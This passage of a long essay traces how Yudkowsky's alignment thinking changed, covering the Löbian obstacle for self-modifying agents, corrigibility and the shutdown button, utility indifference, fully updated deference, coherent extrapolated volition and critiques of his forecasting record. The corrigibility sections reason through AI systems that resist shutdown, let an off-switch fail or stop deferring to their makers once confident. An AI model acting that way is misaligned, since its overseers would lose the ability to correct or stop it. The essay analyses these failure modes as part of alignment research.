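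Yudkowsky expected an AI built without such methods to end up with stable goals too. It would change itself haphazardly and its values might drift until it was intelligent enough to guarantee that its rewrites preserved them, after which they would never change. As in the 2001 argument, the AI wants to keep its goals, but now it keeps whichever ones it has when it learns how, and he no longer suggests that they would return to the right ones by themselves.

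Yudkowsky defended the demand for guarantees in a 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. The other participants included Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that "each self modification is a potentially critical failure", because it changes the code itself and doesn't just add knowledge within a fixed set of algorithms. He trusted statistics within limits. If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel had gone well, he would trust the next one. But once a machine became superintelligent, it would operate under conditions nobody had been able to test, so it would not be another draw from that barrel.

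Steinhardt doubted that a system which had made good decisions 10,000 times would suddenly make a disastrous one. He pointed out that no single part of the brain makes a decision alone, and that the brain keeps working when it loses a part. Yudkowsky answered that human brains do break down, and that humans can't edit their own code. Steinhardt also objected to relying entirely on theorem-proving. They disagreed less on this than it seemed, since Yudkowsky wanted the greatest rigour only in the parts of an AI that control its policies and its changes to itself. He was happy for a well-understood vision system to use ordinary statistical learning.

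### The Löbian obstacle

By then the institute had tried to write down what such a guarantee would look like. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper in June 2013 on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which they had refined at two workshops with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which will approve another, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor. The simplest version of this idea fails because of a theorem in mathematical logic.

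Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, expressed inside T, that T proves φ. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved. The agent A₁ takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action leads to G. A₁ is considering whether to build a successor, A₀, that uses the same rule and the same T.

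1. Building A₀ is itself an action, so A₁ must first prove in T that it leads to G. To do that, A₁ has to show that whatever A₀ does will lead to G.
2. A₁ can't check the successor's actions one by one, because A₀ may be more intelligent and will meet situations that A₁ has not foreseen. But it knows the successor's rule. If A₀ takes an action b, then A₀ has proved that b leads to G. In symbols, A₁ knows □(b → G).
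3. A₁ needs b → G itself, and not just the fact that a proof of it exists. To get from one to the other for actions it can't list in advance, it needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of this kind. In words, T must prove that whatever T proves is true.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. So T can vouch for its proofs of φ only if it already proves φ. If it vouched for all its proofs, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

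The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ, because if T did, φ would be true. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding the new axiom creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which is possible only if T already proved φ.

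The Löbian obstacle is that A₁ would accept any proof by its successor, A₀, if it could see it, but can't accept all such proofs in advance. A₁ could give A₀ a weaker system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But A₀ would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one. An AI that starts a hundred levels up can rewrite itself only a hundred times, far short of a billion, and each version can prove less than the one before. Alternatively, A₁ could check only that A₀ follows the same rule as itself, without proving that the rule leads to G. A₁ would then be giving up its own standard for acting at the most important moment, and its successors could never move to a better system of reasoning.

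Hibbard had raised Gödel's theorem in 2005, and a closely related result did obstruct the institute's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in some cases. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to the AI in *Creating Friendly AI*, which weighs evidence and never waits for a proof, so this result does not refute the 2001 claim. The result undermines the confidence of 2004 more, because the simplest way of keeping a target fixed had failed, and also the hopes of 2008, because an agent that insists on proof faces the obstacle directly.

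### Agents that settle for probability

An agent that requires only high confidence can consider T's proofs very likely to be right without proving that they are. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in this way. But he did not show that such agents tile. Relying on high confidence also brings back the earlier problem that a small doubt about each successor can add up to a large one over a billion successors.

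In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at the institute published a partial answer called logical induction. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and for improving those probabilities over time. A reasoner that uses it learns to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it learns only that its future self will give a statement a probability of at least 80 per cent, it will give the statement at least about that probability now. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for an agent that relies on proof. However, an agent also needs a reason to trust what its future self will do with its beliefs.

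Demski and colleagues take up that question by sketching basic tiling results for agents that choose actions by expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations, and examine the conditions under which an agent's properties last. So by March 2025 there was some mathematical support for the idea that an agent can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, though only under stated conditions. In 2001 Yudkowsky had asserted that a whole architecture could do this, but he described it mostly in words and remarked in passing that he usually distrusted mathematics. His claim about the whole architecture remains unproved, but nobody has shown it to be false.

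### The shutdown button

The institute's research agenda treats preserving an agent's goals and correcting them as separate problems. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists "Vingean Reflection" under reliable designs. That topic covers how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs" has its own heading.

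In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong considered the simplest case of correction, a button that turns the AI off. They wanted the AI to shut down safely when someone pressed the button, and to have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted it to pass this behaviour on to any new subsystems and rewritten versions of itself. Until someone pressed the button, it should work normally.

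Meeting all these requirements at once is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI expects a value of 10 from its normal work and 1 from shutting down. It will lose 9 if someone presses the button, so it will give up anything worth less than 9 to prevent that. It needs no survival instinct to resist, because being off scores lower. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 15, it will try to press the button itself. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without any unusual assumptions about agents.

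The proposal that Soares and colleagues examined most closely is called utility indifference. The designers add a compensation to the value of shutting down, so that the AI expects the same total either way. In the example, the compensation is 10 − 1 = 9. More generally, let p be the chance that someone presses the button, N the expected value of normal work and S the value of shutting down. With a compensation of N − S, the AI's expected value is

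(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

Both p and S have disappeared. The AI plans as if the button did not exist, so it gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it.

It therefore has no reason to look after the button either. Suppose the wire from the button to the power supply is wearing out, and repairing it would reduce the AI's utility by 0.1. The AI expects a utility of 10 if it ignores the wire and 9.9 if it repairs it, so it lets the wire fail. If leaving out the shutdown behaviour makes a helper slightly easier to build, the AI will leave it out. The proposal therefore fails the requirement that the AI pass the behaviour on. It also gives the AI no incentive to ensure that a genuine instruction reaches it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists the same requirement first for such a switch: the AI should want to preserve the switch and its effect even when it can modify itself.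 Correction thus runs into the problem of goal stability again, because the willingness to stop also has to survive every rewrite.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and that the problem was "wide-open". Their results show that utility indifference is inadequate, but not that an AI can't accept correction. They also don't test the method Yudkowsky proposed in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, in which the AI would accept changes because it was uncertain about its supergoal. He had warned there against giving an AI a separate goal of letting its programmers make changes, which he thought would be prone to failure and would set the programmers against the machine. The problems with utility indifference partly support that warning.

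### When the AI stops asking

In 2001, Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI unsure whether Friendliness means X or Y does better if it asks its programmers. It might have a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90 per cent chance after consulting them. He later found a fault in relying on this, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An AI defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, so it has less reason to defer as it learns what they know.

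Suppose an action is worth +10 to the AI if it has understood its makers correctly and −20 if it hasn't. Asking first reduces the value by 1 and always prevents the bad action. If p is the AI's confidence that it has understood, acting at once has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. If the AI asks first, it acts only if the answer is yes, so the expected value is 10p − 1.

| AI's confidence | Act at once | Ask first |
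|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |

The AI asks when it is 70 per cent confident and acts when it is 99 per cent confident. It switches at 95 per cent, where the expected value of acting, 30p − 20, equals that of asking, 10p − 1. If the stakes were higher, with the bad action worth −2,000, the AI would keep asking until it was 99.95 per cent confident. But as long as asking carries any penalty, a sufficiently confident AI will stop asking.

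This is harmless if the confidence is justified, since an AI that really knows what people want does not need their permission. But the calculation uses the AI's own estimate of its accuracy. If it is 99 per cent confident in cases where it is right only 70 per cent of the time, it acts without asking and gets an average of 1, when it could have had 6 by asking.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) brought the disagreement over whether this matters to a wider audience. CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, favours AIs that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The article reduces the objection from Yudkowsky's institute to a joke about an AI whose makers think they have built such a machine. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only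 which colour that is.

That AI would ask sensible questions and accept every correction about colour, so it might look corrigible for a long time. But no answer about colour could lead it to give up paperclips, because it has no uncertainty about them.

Uncertainty about its goal doesn't ensure that the AI will let people switch it off, either. Suppose it is considering three possible goals and believes that its makers know which one is right. When they try to switch it off, it learns that it was probably pursuing the wrong one. It could let them do so and leave the work to them. But if it can infer enough from their behaviour, it could instead avoid being switched off, adopt the goal they seem to want, and pursue it better than they would. It may foresee this and resist while it is still uncertain, because it expects to be better informed later.

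Making human behaviour hard to learn from is unlikely to prevent this. The AI defers only if it expects people to serve the true goal well, in which case their behaviour reveals something about that goal. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has little reason to defer to them. For example, an AI that can't tell whether it should make paperclips or staples can fill half the universe with each, which it would probably rate above anything people would do if they switched it off.

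### Goals that are nearly right

Fully updated deference refutes one of Yudkowsky's hopes from 2001, that an AI would keep accepting correction because it was uncertain about its goal. But he had also tried to make the AI's architecture open to correction. He wrote that if the programmers got "a horrible sinking sensation" about their design, the AI should understand that something had gone deeply wrong. They could even tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, the part of the design that lets it question its own architecture, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly.

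However, the AI needs some rule for interpreting the programmers' dismay. A sound rule may correct many other errors, but if the rule is wrong, the AI will use it to interpret even complaints about the rule itself. The paperclip maker could take its makers' horror as evidence that it had chosen an ugly colour. It would also have the usual reason to stop them from replacing the rule.

So an AI can repair nearly right goals only if it can recognise the remaining error as an error. It can recognise a mistyped speed for one vehicle if it has a sound idea of what its programmers were trying to do. It may not recognise a mistake in that idea, however small the mistake looks to the programmers. Yudkowsky boasted that the AI could correct any error, provided that its causal validity semantics were complete and properly aimed. The argument about deference doesn't refute that claim, but in making the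 proviso he assumed most of what he needed to show. By 2017 he thought that every formal rule anyone had proposed for inferring human values from observations of the world had failed almost at once.

Yudkowsky had an idea of what a solution might look like. The AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal would be wrong even after it accounted for this belief, and that people reaching for the off switch were a sign of the error. Shutting down would then be the only conclusion it could trust. He compared this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus, in which Death, who predicts people's choices very reliably, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses.

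His 2001 rule against concealment had rested on a similar distrust of the AI's conclusions, but only while the AI was young. He had expected a mature AI to be able to rely on its own judgement.

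## What became of extrapolated volition after 2004

By 2004, Yudkowsky had given up two accounts of what an AI should want, and he warned that he might scrap the third, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), within a year. He kept it, and over the next decade his colleagues defended it and placed it in a wider family of proposals. He still described it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that people know how to aim, but he came to think that nobody should attempt it with their first powerful AI. By 2023, he doubted that humans should attempt it at all without first becoming more intelligent.

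### The argument for an indirect approach

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), Nick Tarleton compared CEV with other ideas for making machines behave morally. He thought programming a machine with any particular moral theory would raise many philosophical difficulties and some immediate ethical ones. He preferred a system that discovers what goals people would want such machines to have if they reflected on it. The approach is "meta-level" because the programmers choose a method for answering moral questions and leave the answers open. Tarleton also described parts of the proposal that were still underspecified six years after Yudkowsky's essay.

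In 2011 Yudkowsky complained that people hearing of Friendly AI for the first time tend either to suggest a simple design or to object to constraining our creations at all. He thought the problem had a solution, but not a simple one. He recommended that the AI first learn human values in detail and then use them as the starting point for further reflection, the same order as in CEV.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and Helm made the case at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them to the letter for ever. If people ask it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. If they ask it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If they ask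 it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than reconciling conflicting desires.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules do no better. A powerful AI would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle and get round it, and a rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs a definition of harm. They also reject learning from examples, repeating a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well at first but failed on new pictures of the same forest. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. This is awkward for CEV, because Yudkowsky had written that programmers would have to teach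 the extrapolation to an AI and could not write it out as an ordinary program.

They admit that they have not tested every moral theory on the genie, and they turn to psychology for firmer evidence that people can't state their own values. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photo. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man who had picked a solemn woman said of the other, "I like her smile."

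People also have desires about their desires. Someone may want cake and wish they didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggest giving the AI the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. They hope these values would be more consistent than present ones, leave room for moral progress, and be simpler, and so easier to put into a machine. Yudkowsky had a different reason for extrapolating, which was to keep the hundreds of human drives that any short list would leave out. Nothing in his argument suggests that reflection would reduce their number.

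Muehlhauser and Helm end with open questions, including whose values the AI should extrapolate, how it should do so, and how well human values would survive an imperfect extrapolation. They single out the condition that people "had grown up farther together" as an especially vulnerable part of Yudkowsky's formula.

Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky had told in 1998 that building in human values was the wrong answer, named the general approach "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that people have often been wrong about morality, that philosophers still disagree, and that an error written into a superintelligence might last forever. He also argued that the machine's makers should leave it much of the work of deciding what they should have asked for, because it would be better at this than they were. CEV was his main example. He also considered telling the machine to do whatever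 is morally right, or to follow humanity's extrapolated volition within the limits of what is morally permissible.

An instruction to do what is right may sound like the 1997 goal system, except that in Bostrom's version programmers would give the machine that aim, whereas the young Yudkowsky expected reasoning to produce it. Bostrom pointed out that the instruction could still end badly for humans, because if the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine might convert people into something that feels more of it.

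### Whether Yudkowsky disowned CEV

According to the entry on CEV in an old copy of the LessWrong wiki, however, Yudkowsky "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately" after he published it. According to the same entry, he had confused two definitions of CEV, as an initial dynamic (the first procedure the AI runs) and as a "Nice Place to Live".

The wiki entry presents a revision of the proposal as a rejection of it. Both halves of its claim have some basis in the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky writes that he was "conflating the two purposes" and exclaims, "This essay is already obsolete!" But he was talking about the essay, and his correction removed some rules about compromise from the first procedure while keeping CEV as that procedure.

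Yudkowsky's habit of calling his own work outdated probably encouraged such readings. More than six years after the essay appeared, one reader complained that a document described as obsolete in its own first paragraph does not inspire confidence.

The wiki's claim resurfaced in a recent discussion among readers of the site. One commenter wrote that any mention of CEV should say that its creator had disavowed it almost at once and that nobody really defended it. Another replied that Yudkowsky had "definitely not" disavowed it and that many people would defend it. They guessed that the first commenter had misread his advice not to aim for CEV first. The first commenter found the sentence in the wiki, unsourced, and conceded that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word, but still believed that Yudkowsky disliked the term CEV.

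The correction also contained a mistake. One participant quoted the paragraph of the essay that introduces the two purposes and could not see where the charge of conflating them came from, but Yudkowsky makes that charge a little later in the same section.

The wiki's entry, as last edited on 17 April 2026, no longer contains the disputed sentence. It still lists two main problems with CEV, that it would be very difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. LessWrong also notes that people now often use the term for what an idealised version of a single person would want, without reference to building an AI. For example, a post of 18 April 2026 is titled *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*.

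### A goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky set out his later position in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article he wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital, probably around 2016. He calls CEV the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can align it (make it pursue the goal you intend) even when the goal is complicated. He doesn't expect anyone to have that confidence the first time.

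An AI running CEV acts on its own, with no fixed end to its task, which makes it harder to keep safe than a machine with a limited job. Its instructions are also hard to state. Even "know more" depends on human judgements about what counts as improving someone's knowledge without changing them in some other way. Yudkowsky therefore imagines three layers, in which the programmers build an AI that can learn goals, teach it to do what they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. A fault in either of the lower layers could ruin the one above.

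He recommended that the first project instead build a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out particular jobs for its operators without deciding the future of humanity. It would perform some fairly simple "pivotal act" that removed the immediate danger. CEV would then be what everyone had agreed to try next. He thought trying CEV first would make sense only if it turned out to be much simpler to formalise than it looked and AGI was unusually far away. If AGI was twenty years off or less, he advised planning for a Task AGI.

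In 2004, Yudkowsky presented coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for humanity's first superintelligence. He later ruled it out entirely for a first attempt, saying that it was much harder than "strawberry alignment", his name for getting an AI to do one limited but very difficult thing, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells, without destroying the world. He did not expect today's developers to achieve strawberry alignment either.

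In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to alignment and doubts both. The first is to build an AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated volition, so that it can safely ignore anyone who tries to stop it. He thinks human values are too strange and complicated to teach correctly on the first try, let alone write down. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which pursues something else but lets people correct it. He considers this less hopeless but still likely to be fatal, because resisting correction helps an AI achieve almost any goal. He warns that people who confuse the two approaches may underestimate how hard the problem is.

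The 2001 design had relied on both at once. By 2022 Yudkowsky regarded them as separate problems, with no known solution to either.

Yudkowsky gave up CEV as a plan for the first AI because he thought people would fail to build it, though he believes a working version would be what he wanted. His objection to the 1997 goal system is different, because he believes a working version of it would have killed everyone.

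### Whether human wishes agree

Many critics doubt that CEV would be good even if it worked as designed, because human wishes may not converge. Hibbard predicted in 2005 that they wouldn't. Another critic listed some of the largest disputes in history, including slavery, abortion, taxation and whether women should work outside the home, and thought that Yudkowsky's method could not resolve any of them. A third preferred that people with different values negotiate openly, without anyone claiming to know what people would want if they were wiser.

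Muehlhauser and Helm give an example of how extrapolation might help reconcile conflicting wishes. Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, but their wishes may move closer together if both learn that neither god exists. The example assumes the answer to the religious question, and it works only for disputes that depend on facts. Two people who agree about every consequence of a tax may still disagree about whether it is fair.

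Yudkowsky's main reply is that CEV doesn't require people to agree about everything. "Coherent" describes the wishes the AI should act on, and he doesn't assume that all wishes will cohere. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. This answers critics who think one unresolved dispute would defeat the plan. However, the AI would do less as people disagreed more, and it wouldn't help with the disputes themselves.

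A single person's wishes may be inconsistent too. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function U can represent these preferences, since it would need

U(onions) > U(pineapple) > U(mushrooms) > U(onions).

A friend could still help by offering all three toppings at once, serving the one this person would enjoy most, or just making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. The friend could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If the answer depended too much on how the friend explained this, the friend could go back to one of the simpler kinds of help.

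If the AI found no agreement, even about being killed, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly definition of volition, and he would have them rethink it. The danger is that programmers who keep changing the definition will eventually get an answer they like. He concedes that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose flaws they couldn't see.

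The commenter who withdrew the word "disavowed" raised a harder form of the objection, that different ways of idealising people would give different answers. Someone who first learns more facts and then gains more self-control may end up with different values from someone who does so in the reverse order. Acting only on the coherent wishes doesn't solve this, since each method may produce a different set. The AI could act only on wishes produced by every reasonable method, but somebody would have to decide which methods are reasonable.

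Yudkowsky also defends CEV as something people can agree on before they know what it will produce. He imagines two scientists, one who says an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who says 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴, neither of whom would accept a value in the middle. They could still agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence and prefers simple theories, because each expects it to prove them right. The comparison is imperfect because both scientists are asking the same question, whereas Yudkowsky accepts that people probably don't all have the same moral question in mind. Some may therefore have good reason to expect to lose.

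### Who counts, and who has a veto

CEV includes everyone now alive, including infants and uncontacted tribes. It leaves out animals and the dead, although living people could use their share of influence on behalf of either. Yudkowsky considers this the natural place to draw the line, partly because the living can object if someone else takes control of their future. One reader commented on Arbital that several other rules were just as natural, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. The reader also thought equal weights were an odd way to prevent a conflict over AI, because they would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

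Yudkowsky had also worried in 2004 that a cruel majority might outvote a kind minority. He wrote then that anyone who tampered with CEV to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. On Arbital he proposes a check that comes close to such tampering:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and this second volition approves or rejects the first as a whole.
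3. If it rejects the first, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person that would show no concern for others if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition votes again. If it still says no, the AI shuts down.

Yudkowsky argues that the people who lose influence in the third step can't fairly complain, since they would have done the same to others. The contributors' volition can choose among only three outcomes, which happens to match the limit of about 1.6 bits of influence he set for programmers in 2004. But the third step builds his own moral judgement into the procedure, and the weighting gives the people behind the project a special vote, both of which he had been more reluctant to allow in 2004.

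He hoped that minorities could protect themselves in most cases. In Bostrom's parliamentary model for weighing rival moral theories, each party has limited influence and can use most of it on what it cares about most. A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could then prevail over a majority that doesn't much care.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV. Bargaining depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original model the fallback is to make one of them dictator at random. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if the other 99 per cent all want the same future, with a value of 1, the lottery is worth

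0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. That is slightly worse than getting nothing. The cruel 1 per cent could therefore demand every resource in the universe in return for leaving the others unharmed, and the others would do better to accept.

The flaw is in the fallback, and a different fallback could avoid it. But Yudkowsky drew a broader lesson, which is the closest he has come to repudiating CEV. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that it was probably never a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try, however long they deliberated.

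### From building a Friendly AI to calling for a halt

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky still expected the institute to raise the money, find the people, solve the technical problems and start a superintelligence before anyone else could start an unsafe one. The Task AGI was a more modest version of the same plan, since somebody careful would still have to build it before anyone else built an unsafe AI.

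Yudkowsky later gave up on that too. In a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. In a January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

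Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or what they intended. They propose an international treaty that would make it illegal to have even a small number of the most advanced AI chips without monitoring. They also favour research on making humans more intelligent, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that people as they are now could implement CEV.

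The call for a treaty reverses the position Yudkowsky took in 2003, when he dismissed Hibbard's case for regulation and trusted in better theory. By 2025 he no longer expected anyone to work out that theory in time unless governments stopped the race.

A halt would also postpone the question CEV was meant to answer. The commenter who had called CEV "disavowed" thought its flaws would be worth fixing if developers were likely to try to give an AI human values. But the commenter did not expect them to try, and thought it safer to aim first for an AI that follows instructions or accepts correction. The person who had objected to the word "disavowed" still valued CEV as a common reference point for what a good outcome would look like and how people might one day share the gains from AI fairly.

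## What the early errors say about later judgment

Many people who hear Yudkowsky's call for a halt to AI development can't judge the technical arguments behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust him. Since 2008 his readers have disagreed about whether his early mistakes should count for him or against him.

### A question from 2008

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky admits that his 1997 goal system would have been fatal. A commenter signing as Cormac asked him how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking, and wanted the answer in Bayesian terms. Cormac also said that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

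Yudkowsky replied that he thought his tone was just the way he wrote. Anyone could sound confident or doubtful, in his view, so he asked readers to look at what he did instead. He said his failures had raised his standard for relying on an AI idea and had so far kept him from writing any code. They had also led him to spend a great deal of time on better theories and, more recently, on preparing for a successor.

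Cormac had asked about a change in confidence, but everything Yudkowsky listed in his answer concerns building an AI. Stopping a dangerous project does more than only apologising for it, and a higher standard for designs makes him less likely to launch a bad one. But that standard needn't make him any less sure of his forecasts.

### Garfinkel's list

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made a much longer case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which he posted in June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die and could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, believed this largely because Yudkowsky had said it. He listed six examples of what he considered overconfidence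 by Yudkowsky. He gives Yudkowsky's age only for the first, and the other ages in the table are calculated from the dates.

| Example | Date | Age | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | Up to 1999 | About 20 | Wrong |
| His team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | About 21 | Wrong |
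| A small team with little computing power would build an AI that abruptly took over the world | 2008 | 28 or 29 | Overconfident |
| The existing arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Early 2010s | Early thirties | Overconfident |
| "Coherence arguments", which infer from theorems about consistent choice how an AI would behave, were strong | 2016 | 36 or 37 | Probably overconfident |
| He had not taken this record into account | To 2022 | Up to 42 | A reason to trust him less |

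Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He therefore argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still put the risk that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

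### Youth and disavowal

One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old high-school essay and listed some embarrassing beliefs he held at that age, including that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He also pointed to the disclaimer on Yudkowsky's home page, which attributes everything from 2001 or earlier to a different person.

Garfinkel had twice mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post, but he rejected the comparison because few students conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old forecast closely resembled the current one. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, and thought better of a young man who acted on his unusual beliefs than of one who held them and did nothing.

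Youth is a fair excuse for the first two examples, but not for everything Garfinkel found. By 2005, when Yudkowsky was about 25, he was telling prospective programmers that the institute had a deeper theory than the one in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and that with it the project might need only a few brilliant people. He said this after he had supposedly learned to say that he was not ready, and after every cut-off date in his disclaimers.

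The commenters disagreed about the disavowal. One pointed out that disowning an opinion does not erase the bad prediction from a person's record. The defender answered that how someone responds to a mistake still matters, and that people should trust Yudkowsky more if he had visibly learned from it than if he had blamed it on bad luck.

Both are right, because they are talking about different qualities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the things he calls 90 per cent likely turn out to be true. Admitting a mistake shows that he can change his mind, which is valuable, but it doesn't improve his calibration, and he may move from one confident opinion to another. Lower confidence the next time he made a similar forecast would be better evidence of calibration.

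Garfinkel looked for a place where Yudkowsky said that he had once expected nanotechnology to cause extinction, had been wrong, and had applied the lesson to his AI forecasts, but he didn't find one. He knew about the 2008 essays, but he read them as an account of why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI.

### The "teenaged futurist"

The defender replied by quoting a dialogue in which Yudkowsky had come close to doing so. In it, a paraphrased Luke Muehlhauser brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had made predictions of his own. Yudkowsky concedes that someone might think this relevant, but says he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He calls this an invalid "Argument From Reckless Youth".

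An invented critic then complains that the young man had not even put a probability distribution on his forecasts. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did so in 1999, and that it is unreasonable to hold people then to modern standards or to expect them to have finished refining those standards by nineteen. He credits himself with spreading the practice, remarking that he had not yet told the forerunners of effective altruism to adopt it. He adds that the young man kept a promising future partly because he allowed himself to be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", when he could have hidden the same bad guess inside a respectably wide range of dates.

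His last point is good, because a vague forecaster can never fail so clearly. The historical excuse is weaker because, as another commenter noted, Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, so the idea of putting numbers on forecasts was available.

The dialogue also quotes the forecast that a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Within about two years, the institute's best guess for AI had become about a decade earlier, around 2008 or 2010, though the full range still ran to 2020. The institute called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. In the same period, Yudkowsky wrote that he understood seed AI better than before and might need fewer resources. He had apparently mistaken new ideas for progress, which supports Garfinkel's suspicion that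 he overrated his own insights.

So Yudkowsky had acknowledged the failed forecasts, and Garfinkel's sixth example is too strong. But in the dialogue Yudkowsky defends the young man's character and asks for allowances. He doesn't say that the failure should make anyone, including himself, less sure of a new forecast of extinction.

### Optimism and pessimism

Yudkowsky's mistakes about AI were optimistic. In 1997 he expected a superintelligence to be moral, in 2001 he expected it to repair its own goals, and both times he expected to build it soon. His later claims are pessimistic, so one could argue that he has corrected the old bias and deserves more trust for it.

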